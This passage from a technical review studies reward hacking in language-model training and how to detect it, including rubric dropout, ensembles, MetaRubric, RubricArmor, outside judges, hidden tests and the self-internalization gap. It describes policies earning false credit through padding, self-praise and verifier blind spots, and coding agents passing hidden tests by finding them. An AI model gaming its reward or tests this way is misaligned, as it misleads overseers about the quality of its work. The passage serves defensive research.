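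The paper's own, gentler method finds the individual neurons whose activity correlates most with length, bold text and three other surface features, and fixes them at their median values. This changed fewer than 2% of the neurons. The length-controlled win rate rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points across all four combinations, and the ordinary win rate rose in three, with almost no change in the length of answers. The gains were mostly smaller than those from the length penalty.

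Almost all of these judgments come from language models. In the survey by Lamparth and colleagues, *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023) is an exception because it used human judges. It trains a small second model to absorb the preference for length, then discards that model before reinforcement learning. The judges preferred its policy to one trained with an ordinary reward model 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and its answers were shorter. But none of the 30 papers in the survey measured whether the trained policy had become more confident, which was the side effect in the GRPO experiment.

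## Do ensembles and changing rewards remove the incentive?

Correcting a reward for length leaves the reward model's other biases in place. Developers can use some remedies without first identifying the unwanted feature. They can combine several scorers, so that one scorer's mistake matters less, or change which criteria count toward the reward and how they are combined.

### How an ensemble scores an answer

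An *ensemble* is a group of reward models that score the same answer. The developer combines their scores into one reward by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, such as the variance of the scores.

Suppose three reward models give a plain answer the same score, and then someone adds bold text. This table shows how much the combined reward rises:

| Points each model adds for bold text | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance |
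| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

If only one of the three models scores bold text higher, taking the minimum score removes the incentive to use it, and the variance penalty removes more than half of that incentive. If all three models score it higher, bold text still raises the minimum score by 0.2 points, and the variance penalty has almost no effect.

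The minimum is less reliable when the models score the plain answer differently. If the model that favors bold text scores the plain answer 0 and the others score it 1, bold text raises the minimum from 0 to 0.9, three times as much as it raises the mean. Such gaps can easily arise because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of a model's scores. Developers therefore have to put the models on a common scale before taking the minimum.

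Adding more models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If every model's error has variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of the mean of k models has variance:

> σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

With ρ = 0.5, three models remove a third of the variance, and no number of models can remove more than half. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly argues that adding judges with related training data, architectures and preference signals adds votes without adding as much information. Disagreement can reveal an error that only one judge makes, but not an error that all of them share.

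### What ensembles have achieved

The early results were encouraging. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a gold reward model in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the researchers saw no overoptimisation with either the minimum or the disagreement penalty. Using the mean led to overoptimisation when a quarter of the comparison labels were wrong. Under PPO, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

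Reward models that learn from people can all inherit the same human bias, an important kind of shared error that this design couldn't detect. The gold model defines quality in the experiment, so any preference it has counts as correct, even a preference for bold text.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that optimising a policy against one reward model did not improve its score from another model trained on the same data. Much of what the policy exploited was therefore specific to one model, so ensembles did better than single models. Ensembles worked best when their members came from separate pretraining runs, not just separate fine-tuning runs, which makes the most effective version expensive. Even then, some forms of reward hacking survived because all the members made similar errors.

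Researchers have looked for ensembles that need less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave a single reward model three output heads, which share almost all the computation. This reduced overoptimisation compared with ordinary PPO, in a test with a policy and reward model of 1.3 billion parameters each and a gold model of 6.7 billion. The paper used three heads because earlier work had found no benefit from a fourth or fifth ensemble member. Heads that share a network probably also share many of its errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which giving each member its own small set of trained weights throughout the network protected better against reward hacking than separate heads did.

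Another method, WARM ("weight averaged reward models"), trains several reward models and averages their parameters into one. The developer still has to train them all but runs only one while training the policy. According to *UMM-RM*, averaging makes rewards more reliable on unfamiliar answers. If the models are similar enough to merge, the merged model's score should be close to the mean of their separate scores, so it would add about 0.3 points for bold text in both rows of the table. The merged score also doesn't show how much the separate models disagree.

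More recent work supports a limited role for ensembles. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close to the true reward on the starting model's answers, the gains from optimising it carry over to the true reward. This explains why averaging helps when the members' errors cancel, but errors in the same direction don't cancel. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on evaluators' judgments of its solutions, without using the correct answers. Replacing a single evaluator with an ensemble made the reward smoother, but late in training, accuracy on GSM8K's school maths problems fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The policy had apparently found strategies that worked on all the evaluators.

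### Hiding some of the criteria

A rubric usually contains the same criteria at every training step, so a shortcut that satisfies one of them earns a reward every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random fraction of each rubric's criteria before computing the reward, always keeping at least three. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same criteria and changes the selection at every step.

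Each criterion is equally likely to be dropped, so the average incentive to satisfy one criterion relative to another stays the same before GRPO rescales the rewards. However, a lead spread across several criteria is rewarded more dependably than an equal lead from one. Suppose one answer leads another by 4 points and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped. The lead disappears half the time if it comes from a single criterion, but only one time in 16 if it comes from four criteria worth 1 point each. With only two answers in the group, GRPO's rescaling gives any remaining lead the same weight, whatever its size, so training favours the leading answer in 50% of steps in the first case and 94% in the second.

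Dropout therefore works against tricks that satisfy one criterion, but much less against padding that satisfies many, because an answer that mentions twenty checklist items still satisfies about ten when half the checklist is hidden.

Tricks can also survive if a rubric states the same requirement several times. If the requirement appears three times and each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops them as a unit, which raises the chance of dropping all three to 50%.

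Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policy on benchmark prompts with their own rubrics. This table gives its scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
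| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the policy trained with 50% dropout still averaged 12 points below its peak in the later steps. A developer who stopped ordinary training at its peak would have a better model than one who used dropout and trained to the end.

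The gains in medicine are also uncertain. The largest, 3.0 points, came from a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 26.2 with 50% dropout and 23.2 without it. A second run with the same dropout rate scored 23.1, which eliminates the gain. Block Dropout's reported 2.8-point advantage at this size comes from comparing the later run of each method, but comparing the earlier runs gives a 1.1-point disadvantage. The other settings had one run each, so only the larger gains in science are clearly outside the variation between runs.

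Dropout takes very little compute because it needs no extra calls to the verifier. However, dropping 60% of the medical criteria left the policy slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

When a reward adds up separate criteria, several easy items can make up for a missed critical one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes *protocol-level rubrics*, which sort the criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if all its criteria hold:

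> reward = (weight of the groups that hold completely) / (weight of all groups)

Under the earlier warfarin rubric, the long answer with the false claim about food scored 0.92, and the single checked sentence scored 0.69. The criteria could instead be split into two groups, with the signs of bleeding (4 of the 13 points) in one and the other three criteria, including the one on medical errors (1 point), in the other. The long answer would then fail the larger group and score 4/13, or 0.31, while the checked sentence would still score 0.69. This result depends on the grouping, since both answers would score 0.62 if the criterion on errors were grouped with the signs of bleeding.

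Each group also has a *failure clause*, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care. An answer with that fault gets no credit for the group, whatever else it contains. A language model writes the groups and clauses once, before training, and the verifier then gives one verdict per group.

The researchers compared several ways of combining the medical criteria, using Qwen3-4B and three training runs for each. The outside judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers on the held-out physicians' criteria and on rubric coverage:

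| Training reward | Physicians' criteria | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Separate criteria, added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Protocol-level rubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

The protocol-level rubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points that ordinary rubric training had lost on the physicians' criteria, with no loss of coverage. Partial credit and a single overall score worked about as well, so the strict all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In all the better methods, the verifier scores the criteria together instead of separately.

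Much of the incentive to add material remains because the groups' scores are still added together. The policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the starting model's. Judges who compared the two models without a rubric disagreed about which was better.

The failure clauses did change the incentive. An unnecessary high-risk test lowered the protocol-level reward by 5.8 points, whereas it had barely affected the ordinary rubric reward. But after training, removing the clauses reduced the score on the physicians' criteria by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

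Supervised training avoided the loss. A model trained to imitate example answers from the same dataset scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria, higher than the starting model. But its GPQA-Diamond score fell by 5.1 points, and the 8-billion-parameter version's fell by 12.0, whereas both versions improved with the protocol-level rubric.

Regrouping a rubric costs one round of generation per prompt. The researchers didn't measure how it affects the cost of the verifier during training.

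### Revising the rubric during training

Vague wording makes it easier for a verifier to give false credit. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that a verifier had credited with meeting a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete the content the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the edited answers whose originals it had credited, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%.

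MetaRubric periodically pauses training to revise the rubric. A language model reads the policy's recent answers and proposes clearer wording, such as replacing "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". The new wording must bring the verifier's judgments closer to those of a reference panel on held-out answers without changing the requirement. MetaRubric also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails.

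The reward is also stricter. The verifier scores whether a criterion is satisfied, whether the required content is present and whether the evidence supports it, and the lowest score determines the credit. Unsupported claims anywhere in the answer can cap the total, and a separate factor lowers it for answers that are irrelevant, incoherent or padded.

Qwen3-4B's accuracy on HealthBench-Hard, as judged by GPT-5.5, was 8.8 before training, 10.6 after GRPO with a fixed rubric and 13.0 with MetaRubric. On PubMedQA, which consists of biomedical questions with known answers, the corresponding scores were 52.6%, 72.4% and 78.4%. However, Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, reached 13.3 and 76.6% without MetaRubric. Much of the improvement over GRPO may therefore be possible without revising the rubric.

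It is also unclear which part of MetaRubric helps. A model retrained on only the final rubric scored just 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard. Fan and Yoon suggest the sequence of revisions matters because it keeps the rubric matched to the policy's current errors. A version that kept the stricter scoring but froze the rubric scored about 9.9, lower than ordinary GRPO. Each configuration had only one training run, so these differences could be due to chance. Every version they compared included the factor that penalises padding, so its own effect is unknown.

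MetaRubric takes more work than dropout. Each prompt needs a second version with one fact changed and a rubric to match, the verifier gives three scores per criterion, and each revision requires more language model calls.

### Repairing the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find a rubric's omissions before a policy can exploit them. In their method, RubricArmor, a language model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion. In one example, the only criterion is naming the capital of France, and the answer correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. A judge that can't see the rubric confirms that the fault is real and serious. In a separate call, the model then revises the rubric, and RubricArmor accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses credit and a reviewer approves the change. The process stops after seven rounds,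 or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers a higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly changed. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible faults instead of writing out the bad answer.

GPT-4.1, an outside judge, also scored policies trained on the repaired rubrics higher. For Qwen2.5-7B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.9% before training, 30.2% with the original rubrics and 33.6% with the repaired ones. The average on HealthBench-Hard rose from 28.9 before training to 29.6 with the original rubrics and 32.2 with the repaired ones. Since training on the original rubrics also improved the model, these results don't show that repair can prevent a loss of quality. The paper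 calls its evidence on reward hacking indirect.

RubricArmor runs several rounds of model calls per prompt, but it does this only once, and more than half of the prompts stop early. Its weakness resembles that of an ensemble whose members share errors. The same language model acts as attacker, judge and repairer, so the rubric will probably still miss any fault that the model can't recognise.

### Limiting how far training goes

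A KL penalty or an early stop leaves the incentive in place but limits how far the policy can follow it. Both can therefore protect qualities that nobody has thought to measure. To raise the share of answers with some feature from p₀ to p, a policy must move a KL distance of at least:

> p · log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

Raising a feature from 1% of answers to 50% requires a KL distance of at least 1.6 nats from the starting model, while raising one from 30% to 60% can take as little as 0.19. A limit on KL distance is therefore much better at blocking behaviour that the starting model rarely shows than at stopping common behaviour, such as writing lists, from becoming more common.

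A KL penalty limits improvements too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a penalty with β = 0.04, and the score on the physicians' criteria recovered, but only because the policy had almost stopped learning. Coverage and answer length also returned to near their starting values. A smaller penalty can still be a useful supplement, as in the PPO experiments with ensembles.

Early stopping works when quality rises before it falls. In the medical run without dropout by Yang, Guo and colleagues, the outside judge's score peaked around step 240, so stopping there would have kept the whole gain. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps of ordinary rubric training, which leaves little time to stop. With the protocol-level rubric, that score ended at 35.3 but was still 50.3 at step 50, so a better reward can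 make early stopping more practical.

The developer can't use the training reward to decide when to stop training, because it keeps rising after quality falls. Yang, Guo and colleagues used an outside judge that cost 20 times as much per token as the verifier, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for scoring every training answer.

### Reaching a quality that no scorer counts

These remedies handle a missing criterion differently. Suppose the warfarin rubric has no criterion about medical errors. None of three perfect verifiers would penalise the false claim about food, so combining them wouldn't help. Dropout can only hide existing criteria, and grouping can only combine them. MetaRubric's revisions may not add requirements, but its cap for unsupported claims could still penalise the false claim.

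RubricArmor could find the omission, because its attacker might write this answer. A failure clause could also cover medical errors if the model that writes it predicts them. Both methods work by adding the omitted quality to the reward, and both depend on a model detecting the fault.

In the medical experiments by Ryu and colleagues, directly rewarding the missing quality, the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, also worked far better than reweighting the rubric. An ensemble could make such a score less dependent on one judge's mistakes, but someone first had to notice that unnecessary and incorrect sentences weren't being penalized.

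## How can the shift be detected, and what can a held-out evaluation show?

The training score can't reveal effort substitution, because it rises whether the policy improves or just produces more of what the score counts. Detecting the shift takes a second measurement. The main methods compare different things and have different blind spots:

| Method | What it compares | Main blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
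| Tracking counted features | Answers to the same prompts at different stages of training | Features that nobody has listed |
| Outside judge | The training verifier and a stronger judge, on the same answers | Biases that both share |
| Judging without the rubric | A judge's verdicts with and without the rubric | Faults that the judge overlooks |
| Hidden tests | Visible tests and tests kept out of training | Qualities that no test measures |
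| Self-internalization gap | The policy's own probabilities with and without the rubric | Qualities missing from the rubric |

### Tracking counted features

A team can give each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) the same prompts and count the words, bold text, claims or disclaimers in the answers. Comparing answers to the same prompt matters because pooling prompts can hide a trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled their prompts, answers that met more rubric criteria seemed to contain the same number of false claims or fewer, but among answers to the same prompt, those that met more criteria contained more false claims. The pooled result was misleading because answers to hard prompts met fewer criteria and also contained more errors.

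Wang and colleagues planted known errors in a verifier and used two signals to date the start of reward hacking: the average amount that the planted error added to the reward, and the share of high-scoring answers that had the rewarded feature. They defined the start as the first step at which both signals passed a threshold, tried 12 pairs of thresholds, and took the most common result. Every answer with the feature earned the same bonus of 0.5, so both signals measure how common the feature is, and the date marks a shift in output rather than a loss of quality.

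The odds ratio in this table compares how common each feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means that it was more common in good ones. The last column gives the estimate of a detector that saw only the training logs:

| Training data | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Start (step) | Detector's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |
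| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions | A fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |

Features that already accompanied good answers generally spread earliest. They are also the easiest to mistake for improvement, because early in training an answer with the feature is more likely to be good. In five of the six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common in the first 100 steps, so a team that checks only every few hundred steps may find it already established.

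Some warning signs can be detected without a judge. In Yang and colleagues' science run without dropout, every answer late in training reached the length limit. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, averaged 0.295 in that period, compared with 0.347 with dropout.

Counting works only for features that somebody has listed. To find unlisted features, a team can compare high- and low-scoring answers to the same prompt, as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins. It can also have a language model search the training logs. The detector in the table is an agent that sees the prompts, answers, scores and rubrics, but not the planted bonus. It compares early and late answers, proposes a feature, writes code to measure it, and narrows down when the feature began to spread.

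Its estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also detected the hacking in all six runs, but its average error was between 33 and 70 steps, depending on the underlying model. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores didn't help. Every run in this comparison contained hacking of a single planted feature, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or whether it could separate several features.

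### Comparing the training score with a stronger judge

Feature counts don't measure quality, so Yang and colleagues had two models grade the same benchmark answers. GPT-4o-mini was the training verifier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the outside judge. In the medical run without dropout, both scores rose until about step 240. GPT-4o-mini's score then kept rising, to 72%, while Claude's fell. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points.

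The size of the gap between the two judges' scores is weak evidence of hacking, because one judge may be stricter. A judge that always gives 10 points too few lowers its whole curve by 10 points, but this can't make a rising curve fall. Yang and colleagues therefore treat only the divergence of the two curves as a sign of hacking.

This argument fails if the outside judge's error changes as the policy changes. Suppose the judge unfairly subtracts 2 points for every 100 words, and training adds 500 words without affecting quality. The judge's score falls by 10 points, which looks like reward hacking. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also examine individual criteria. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were accepting criteria that Claude rejected. The reverse happened in at most 3.1% of cases. The policy trained without dropout did worst on criteria about the user's context,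 meeting 31.3% of them at step 600, compared with 44.0% for the policy trained with 50% dropout. A general bias against long answers would not obviously produce that pattern.

Judges who all use the same rubric can't reveal what it omits, so a team also needs verdicts given without it. In the medical run with the strong verifier, Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reached the same majority verdict with and without the rubric on only 27.8% of prompts.

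Using both comparisons helps to show whether the fault lies in the verifier or the rubric. When judges rated medical answers without the rubric, training with the weak verifier had lowered the overall rating by 2.3 points on a 7-point scale, and training with the strong one by about 1 point. In science, the falls were 1.65 and 0.31 points. The stronger verifier therefore prevented more than half of the loss, and an incomplete rubric may account for much of the rest. Experiments by Ryu and colleagues showed that the size of the loss still depends on the judge's instructions.

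### Hidden tests

For software, hidden tests can replace the outside judge. They expose code that works only in the cases covered by the visible tests, and an impressive explanation doesn't affect the result. But they miss unreadable or fragile code, as METR's maintainer reviews showed, and an agent that finds the hidden tests or a published solution can pass without solving the task.

A gap between visible and hidden test results is also hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a model passes 60% of the visible tests and 50% of the hidden ones before training, and 90% and 70% after. The gap has doubled, but the software it writes is better. If the hidden result had instead fallen to 45%, training would have made the software worse by that measure. A team should therefore run the hidden tests on the starting model too, and have someone read a sample of the solutions to distinguish cheating from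 honest failure.

### The self-internalization gap

Grading every checkpoint with a panel of leading models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a diagnostic, the *self-internalization gap*, that needs only the policy and the rubrics. For each of 300 prompts, they put the rubric into the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable each answer is under the same policy, first with the rubric in the prompt and then without it:

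> gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in view. If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log(0.40/0.50) = −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap near zero means that the policy now writes much the same answers without the rubric as it would with it.

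When the policy learns to earn false credit instead, its ordinary answers should stop moving toward the answers it writes when told the criteria. The results fit this explanation. In each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score was best.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. The two runs with the weak verifier are a better test, because the panel's score peaked in the middle of training. The gap peaked at about the same time, while the verifier's own score peaked at or near the end. For larger policies trained on the medical prompts, the gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step with 14 billion parameters and 75 steps apart with 32 billion. Across the three sizes,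 stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, while stopping at the verifier's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%. Even with the worse choice, the loss was small because the panel's score declined only slightly.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked two other explanations for the shrinking gap. One was that the answers written with the rubric had become worse, but the panel's score for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. The other was that longer answers contain more predictable text. But answers grew more with the weak verifier than with the strong one (to 4.1 times their original length in medicine, compared with 2.8 times), and the gap shrank less.

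The gap can't detect what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap was still shrinking near the end, so a team that relied on it alone would have kept training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

### Why a fixed audit set can't certify a correction

Developers often test a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution or overcorrection, even if the true reward of every answer in the set is known.

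The proof constructs four cases with identical audit results. Each answer has three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and accuracy. The true reward is accuracy, the proxy reward is the sum of all three, and the corrected reward is that sum without length. The audit set and all three rewards are the same in every case, so any score computed from them is also the same, including how often the corrected reward ranks two answers correctly.

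Only the starting policy differs. As explained earlier, removing one point of reward per unit of length changes each other feature by minus its covariance with length, divided by β. If every nonzero covariance is 0.5 or −0.5 and β = 1, the results are:

| The starting policy's longer answers are | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
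| Less accurate and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side shift |
| More accurate and less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful bias substitution |
| More accurate | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Knowing the true rewards doesn't help because the audit answers aren't the ones the policy will write. The theorem would not apply if the audit set came from the starting policy, since the four sets would then have different covariances. But standard benchmarks for reward models use the same answers whatever policy the developer plans to train. The theorem shows only that audits can be uninformative, not that they always are. Lamparth and colleagues cite a practical example from *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), where the reward model that scored highest on the benchmark RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

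Scores that depend only on rankings also can't detect changes in the scale of the rewards, which a correction can cause unintentionally. Doubling every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. In the ibuprofen example with β = 2, this would raise the probability of the list of warnings from 58% to 94%.

Under the second theorem, a team can tell which outcome occurred if it measures the true reward and every other unwanted feature on answers from two policies, one trained with the original reward and one with the corrected reward. The proof is short because changes in these quantities define the possible outcomes. The hard part is getting a trustworthy measure of quality and a complete list of unwanted features. With an incomplete list, the team can conclude at most that there was "no substitution within the measured panel".

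The theorem also uses averages, so it misses a policy that becomes more confident on hard questions and equally less confident on easy ones. Measuring many features makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to have changed when none has. Lamparth and colleagues accept more false alarms so that they miss fewer substitutions.

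They surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference training, and none supplied the evidence that the second theorem requires. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes from the survey's own re-tests. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't track a stated list of other features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the change in the policy's quality. The published results therefore can't rule out substitution, though this doesn't mean that the corrections failed.

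Lamparth and colleagues recommend four practices for anyone who claims to have corrected a bias:

1. Use the corrected reward model in best-of-n or a short training run, and report the effect on quality.
2. Measure other features of the resulting answers, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report the scale of the rewards before and after the correction.
4. Repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families, and measure the reward model's reliance on a feature among answers to the same prompt.

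### Stopping and selecting with a held-out evaluation

A team can also remedy the shift by using a held-out evaluation to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep. In the medical experiments by Yang and colleagues, for example, a team that reliably picked the best checkpoint would have gained almost nothing from dropout.

However, picking the highest score also selects for luck. If 30 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. The exaggeration is smaller if the errors are correlated, as they usually are when every checkpoint answers the same prompts. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on new prompts removes this exaggeration.

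New prompts don't help if the judge is biased. For example, if the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, the points the judge adds for style have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are independent and normally distributed, then 20% of the winner's expected lead comes from style. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5 points among later candidates, style accounts for 80%. Selection therefore becomes less reliable as the candidates become more alike, which is likely to happen late in a project.

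The pressure is greater if the team changes the reward after each evaluation and trains again. The team then keeps the changes that raise the judge's scores, so the judge becomes part of the training loop even though its scores never enter the reward. Lamparth and colleagues warn that each round of correction can leave a new bias for the next round to fix. OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, because user approval was both a training signal and a reason to release the model.

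These experiments don't measure how quickly a held-out evaluation becomes less useful as it is reused. Yang et al. and Mahmoud et al. used their outside judges to observe training, not to choose among many successive rewards. The calculations above suggest that choosing once among a few dozen checkpoints is fairly safe, but they can't show how many rounds of revision are too many.

Contamination is a separate problem, in which evaluation prompts also appear in the training data, so a high score may reflect practice on those questions. Yang and colleagues found overlap between their science training data and the benchmark ResearchQA, so they reported results only for the 368 validation prompts that the policy had not trained on. Close paraphrases are harder to find than exact matches, which are easy to remove.

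### Shared biases and human experts

A held-out judge can favor the same features as the reward. Wang and colleagues trained two policies on instructions, one with a bonus for self-praise and one without. On IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the policy with the bonus scored 23.7 and the other scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the policy with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 against 8.5. They suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may share some of the preferences that the policy learned to exploit. They didn't test this directly, but an easy test would be to add self-praise to otherwise unchanged answers and have the judge compare the two versions.

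Choosing judges from different developers reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Each member of the panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but the judges' agreement with human experts was only about 80 out of 100 on macro-F1. These figures come from different measures applied to different answers, and experts also disagree with each other. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat agreement among models as proof that the models are right.

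The weak verifier also did better against the experts' labels than it did in training. It scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, only 4 to 6 points below the strong verifier, but during training it gave false credit far more often. The experts had labelled answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained to exploit either verifier. A verifier that is accurate on ordinary answers may be much less accurate on answers from a policy that has been rewarded for exploiting its mistakes over hundreds of training steps.

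Experts are therefore most useful if they compare answers from the starting policy and the trained one without knowing which is which. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall to 40%. Experts can also examine cases where judges with and without the rubric disagree, although these cases alone would give a misleading overall win rate. Human judgments have biases too, as the votes for longer answers on Chatbot Arena showed, so experts should check the claims in each answer instead of only stating a preference.

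### A protocol for a training team

A team could combine these methods as follows:

1. Before training, list the features that the reward might favour and the qualities that it omits. Add each feature to otherwise unchanged answers, and see whether the training verifier or the outside judge scores them higher.
2. Set aside separate prompts for monitoring, for choosing a checkpoint and for a final test. Remove these prompts and close paraphrases from the training data, and save the starting policy's answers to them.
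3. Every 20 to 25 steps, record answer length, the listed features, the training score and the outside judge's score on the monitoring prompts. If the reward is a rubric, record the self-internalization gap too.
4. Pause if the outside score falls at two checks in a row while the training score rises. Read the highest-scoring answers and search the logs for features that nobody listed.
5. Choose a checkpoint with the second set of prompts, and record how many candidates were compared.
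6. On the final set, compare the chosen checkpoint with the starting policy, using a judge that took no part in training or selection. Show it the answers in both orders and without the rubric, and have experts compare at least 200 pairs blind.
7. If the result leads to a change in the reward, replace the final set before the next test. Train policies with the old and new rewards from the same starting point, and compare their quality, length, confidence and sycophancy.
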